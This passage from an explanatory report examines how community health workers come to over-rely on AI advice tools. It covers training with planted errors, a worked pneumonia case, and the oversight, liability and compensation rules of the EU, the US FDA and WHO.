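
Pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators, and CHWs could likewise practise with AI mistakes. A trainer would give them cases with some correct and some deliberately wrong advice, let them decide, then explain which answers were wrong and what they could have noticed. The explanation matters because people often fail to work this out from patients' outcomes.

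*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) showed this with practising physicians. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors treated 60 invented patients with an invented drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

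After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient had recovered, but they generally kept trusting the labels. In the second experiment the drug didn't work at all, and they didn't notice that either.

Their own decisions may have hidden the error. Suppose a doctor gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 15 of the 30 "barely sensitive" ones. On average, 18 patients in the first group and 13.5 in the second will recover, even though the drug works equally well in both. The doctor sees more recoveries in the first group and concludes that the AI was right. A CHW could make the same mistake if she visited mainly the children her app had marked as high risk, because she would find more sick children among them.

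These experiments didn't test training, but they suggest that trainers should point out each planted error rather than rely on workers to notice it. General lessons about AI may not be enough. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that knowing more about AI either had no effect on clinicians' decisions or made them worse.

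Any course about AI errors might also lead workers to reject good advice. Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time, and the course cuts the share of wrong advice a CHW follows from 60% to 40%. In 1,000 cases, she would follow 30 fewer wrong answers. But if the course also lowered the share of correct advice she follows from 90% to 85%, she would reject about 43 more correct answers. Trainers should therefore score workers both on cases where the tool is right and on cases where it is wrong.

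Practice takes time away from visits, but a supervisor could fit a few cases into a monthly meeting. Planted errors belong only in clearly marked exercises, because a CHW who saw one among real answers might act on it before anyone could correct it.

### A child with cough and fast breathing

Suppose a CHW visits a 14-month-old boy who has had a cough for three days. Her programme allows her to treat pneumonia with antibiotics at home if the child has no danger signs. Under World Health Organization guidelines, fast breathing means at least 50 breaths a minute for a baby aged 2 to 11 months, and at least 40 from 12 months up to age five.

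Her app combines several of these designs, but she types the boy's age as 4 months instead of 14. In the last column, "untested" means that none of the studies described so far tried that step.

| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Look for danger signs** | The boy is alert and drinking, and his chest doesn't pull in. With any danger sign, she would refer him immediately. | Congolese CHWs did this better with a simplified tool and training, without AI. |
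| **2. Count his breaths** | She counts 46 in a minute. The app gives no advice until she enters the number. | Untested as a condition for AI advice. |
| **3. Record her own decision** | She chooses pneumonia. The app doesn't show this to the LLM. | Forcing designs reduced over-reliance in the general public. The results for clinicians are mixed, and no comparison has involved CHWs. Hiding her answer from the LLM is untested. |
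| **4. Read the advice** | The app says: "No fast breathing. At 4 months, the limit is 50." | Easily checked explanations helped members of the public solve mazes. Untested with CHWs. |
| **5. Check the reason** | The two answers differ, so the app asks her to confirm his age. She looks at his vaccination card and corrects it, and the advice changes to pneumonia. | Untested. |
| **6. Call a nurse if they still disagree** | She doesn't need to. | Ethiopian CHWs already phone supervisors for advice. The effect on over-reliance is untested. |
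| **7. Discuss the case later** | Her supervisor uses the wrong age as a practice case at the next meeting. | Untested. |

She gives the antibiotic, tells the mother which danger signs mean the boy must go to a clinic, and arranges to see him again. The protocol already requires the breath count, so the app adds perhaps half a minute to the visit.

The typing mistake was found because the CHW knew that 46 breaths a minute was fast for a boy of his age. If she had thought it was normal, her answer would have matched the app's, and step 5 would not have happened. The app should therefore ask her to confirm the child's age before every answer that depends on it, even when she and the app agree.

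## Who is responsible when a worker follows wrong advice?

If the CHW who visited the boy with a cough had missed her app's mistake, she might have left his pneumonia untreated, and his family could have blamed her, the app's developer or the health programme that gave her the app. Current rules mostly require designers to help users check advice, but leave the decision to the user. They don't specify who should be held responsible for the harm, and they are usually written for users who can judge the advice.

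### The EU's rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical ones. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

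- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, also has duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may be dangerous, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

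A health ministry under such a law would arguably break it by asking a CHW to oversee diagnoses she had not been trained to judge. The ministry, not the CHW, would then be responsible for the failure. But the Act would not normally cover a tool used only in India or Rwanda.

The Act is also weaker on automation bias than it appears. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but it sets no limit on how much wrong advice they may follow. Awareness alone did little to reduce the bias among Skitka's students. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a critique of Article 14, adds that people trust accurate systems more and so supervise them less well.

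Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might only confirm that a chatbot displays a warning about mistakes. The chatbot version that told ASHAs a colleague's story could have passed that test by adding a one-line warning, even though an experiment would have exposed the problem.

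The oversight rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed stand-alone uses, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the law firm CMS. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

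The same regulation softened a training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

Under a separate proposal, the high-risk requirements, including the oversight rules, would no longer apply to medical devices by default, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU.

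### The US test: can the user review the reasons?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but US law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, and must give its recommendations to a health care professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

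The FDA interprets the last condition with automation bias in mind. It warns that the bias gets worse when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption. For other software, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, and a notice when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. It says some developers may also need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's advice.

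The exemption does not clearly cover CHWs. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to administer health care. Its examples include nurses, pharmacists and technologists but not CHWs, though a general category at the end of the list might include some of them. Software that advises patients or caregivers counts as a device, so a chatbot for uncertified CHWs might face stricter rules than the same chatbot for doctors. That makes sense if CHWs are less able to review the basis for its advice. An AI tool that reads chest X-rays counts as a device regardless of who uses it.

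Since January 2026 the FDA has no longer intended to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate".

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when they were given a list of options than when they were given a single answer, so requiring a list may not be safer.

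### WHO guidance and the countries where CHWs work

The World Health Organization (WHO) warns in its guidance on large multimodal models, which can work with images and other data as well as text, that these models are likely to encourage automation bias among health professionals. It says the danger is greater for patients and other laypeople without medical expertise, who have no basis for challenging an answer. Many CHWs fall between these two groups.

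The WHO guidance gives governments the main responsibility for setting standards, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, says the guidance also makes recommendations on liability and calls for ways to compensate patients harmed by AI. But it has no legal force until a government adopts it.

Kenya's regulator found that AI Consult was outside its scope, which doesn't mean it judged the tool safe. The finding left Penda to decide which mistakes should trigger a red alert and how officers should respond to one.

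India's medical device rules have covered software intended for diagnosis or treatment since 2020. An AI tool that looks for tuberculosis on X-rays fits that description, but a chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions from government manuals is harder to classify. Liability is also unclear. In England, a patient can sue the hospital trust that employs a careless doctor. India's government officially treats ASHAs as volunteers rather than employees, so a family might find it harder to hold the state responsible for an ASHA's mistake.

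Data protection laws in Rwanda and Kenya give people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. That right offers little protection if a CHW formally makes the decision. It also doesn't determine whether she was at fault for following advice from a tool her own ministry gave her.

### Is it fair to blame the worker?

The argument against blaming the worker starts with what she could have known. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department, where a guideline tells her to use an AI system for chest pain. She believes, correctly, that the system is more accurate than the average heart specialist. It gives a 76% chance of one condition, which fits the patient's symptoms, so she starts the recommended treatment. But the patient has a rarer condition for which that treatment is dangerous.

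The doctor made the decision, but her employer told her to trust the system and gave her little time to question it. Holm and colleagues argue that even conscientious professionals will predictably follow some wrong advice, and that most who do are not negligent. The argument is stronger for an ASHA, who has less training and may have nobody to ask.

English negligence law would probably protect many workers who follow wrong advice. A defendant is generally not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would accept what they did, provided that body's view has a logical basis. When 16 ASHAs read a wrong answer to an ambiguous question, accompanied by a colleague's story, all of them said they would follow the answer, so it would be difficult to argue that any one of them was unusually careless.

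This protects the worker but may leave the patient without compensation. Holm and colleagues point out that accurate AI could reduce injuries while making it harder for those who are still injured to win compensation, because nobody acted carelessly.

The argument does not excuse everything. A professional who accepts obviously flawed advice can still be negligent, and what is obvious depends on her training. In these invented cases, the responsibility falls on different people:

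| What goes wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| **A chatbot gives a wrong dose for a drug she never studied** | The developer, or a clinician who approved the answer |
| **A chatbot quotes a vaccination rule that has changed** | Whoever keeps its guidelines up to date |
| **An app judges a 14-month-old by the limit for a baby of 4 months, because she typed the wrong age** | The worker, and the designer who left out a check |
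| **An app advises home care for a child with convulsions, and she agrees** | The developer, and the worker if she had learned to refer such children |

### Does accountability make people check?

The opposing argument is that people who won't have to answer for a mistake have less reason to look for it. Holm and colleagues report that critics of no-fault compensation make a version of this argument, saying that it weakens the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

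In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But those participants could check the automation against other, more reliable instruments, while an ASHA who sees an unfamiliar drug dose on her screen has no similar way to check it.

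Blame may even increase over-reliance when a worker can't tell good advice from bad. Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time and she is right 60% of the time on her own. If her supervisor blames her for every mistake, she can expect blame in 150 of 1,000 cases by always following the tool and in 400 by always ignoring it, so her safest choice is to always follow it. If she can avoid blame by referring patients, she may send nearly all of them to the clinic instead.

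Accountability also encourages workers to do whatever their supervisor measures, which at Penda was resolving alerts, whether or not the alerts were right. Harsh treatment can also hide errors. The ASHA who was scolded in public stopped asking about her mistakes afterward.

A supervisor could avoid some of these problems by holding a CHW responsible for steps she knows how to do, such as looking for danger signs and counting breaths, but not for every wrong answer she fails to recognise. No experiment appears to have tested this with CHWs who use AI.

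### Does the worker's final decision protect patients?

Developers and ministries often cite the worker's final decision as a safeguard. It stops some mistakes, but the ASHAs in Rajasthan and the clinical officers in Kenya both rejected only about 40% of the bad advice they saw.

A programme that overestimates how often workers catch harmful answers may release a tool that isn't ready. Suppose it will accept workers acting on at most one harmful answer in every 1,000 answers the tool gives. If workers catch 90% of harmful answers, the tool can give one harmful answer in every 100. If they catch only 40%, the limit is about one in 600, so the tool has to be six times as safe.

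Leaving the final decision to a worker has legal effects even when it does little for patients. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to refuse decisions based "solely" on automated processing, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024). That right doesn't seem to cover a system that only assists a professional. The AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't fill the gap, because it excludes medical devices.

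A worker who approves every AI recommendation may not count as a real decision-maker. Official EU guidance quoted by Holm and colleagues requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. It is uncertain whether courts will extend that reasoning to medicine, but if they did, evidence of widespread over-reliance could bring a supposedly advisory tool under the stricter rules for automated decisions.

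*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) recommends making it easy for clinicians to disagree with the AI and requiring them to confirm its recommendations explicitly before these enter the record. Making disagreement easier could help a CHW, but requiring confirmation might only create written proof that she accepted the mistake, unless the app also gives her something she can check. Gitau also notes that the AI Act doesn't settle how clinicians, developers and institutions should share responsibility.

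### Compensation without proof of fault

Holm and colleagues propose separating compensation from blame. Under a no-fault scheme, a patient would have to show that an outcome was unexpected and harmful, but nobody would have to prove why the AI made a mistake or whether the worker should have noticed it.

New Zealand has had a no-fault scheme for personal injury since 1974. For injuries from medical treatment, claims staff gather the evidence and patients can appeal the decision. A levy on earners and general taxation pay for this cover. A similar fund for AI errors could also collect money from developers, and could sue them when poor design caused the harm, which would keep some pressure on them to build safer tools. Patients could still bring a negligence claim when a worker's conduct was clearly unacceptable.

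Holm and colleagues think ordinary product liability would not be enough. Some legal systems may not treat software as a product, although a 2024 EU directive now explicitly does. More fundamentally, even a good AI system makes occasional mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that the system is defective.

Cost is the objection that most often stops no-fault schemes. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the LLM behind AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient. If one patient in 100,000 received $1,000, payments would add one cent per patient. At one in 10,000, payments would add 10 cents, more than twice the cost of the LLM. These claim rates are hypothetical, and running the scheme would cost extra.

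A scheme for CHWs' patients would also have to distinguish harm caused by bad advice from harm caused by the illness. If a chatbot wrongly recommends home care and a child dies of pneumonia, the child might have died even with a referral, especially if the clinic was hours away. The family may not know that the CHW consulted a chatbot. Without a record of the question, the answer and what the CHW did next, the family would have little chance of making a claim, and the CHW would struggle to show that she had followed the advice in good faith.
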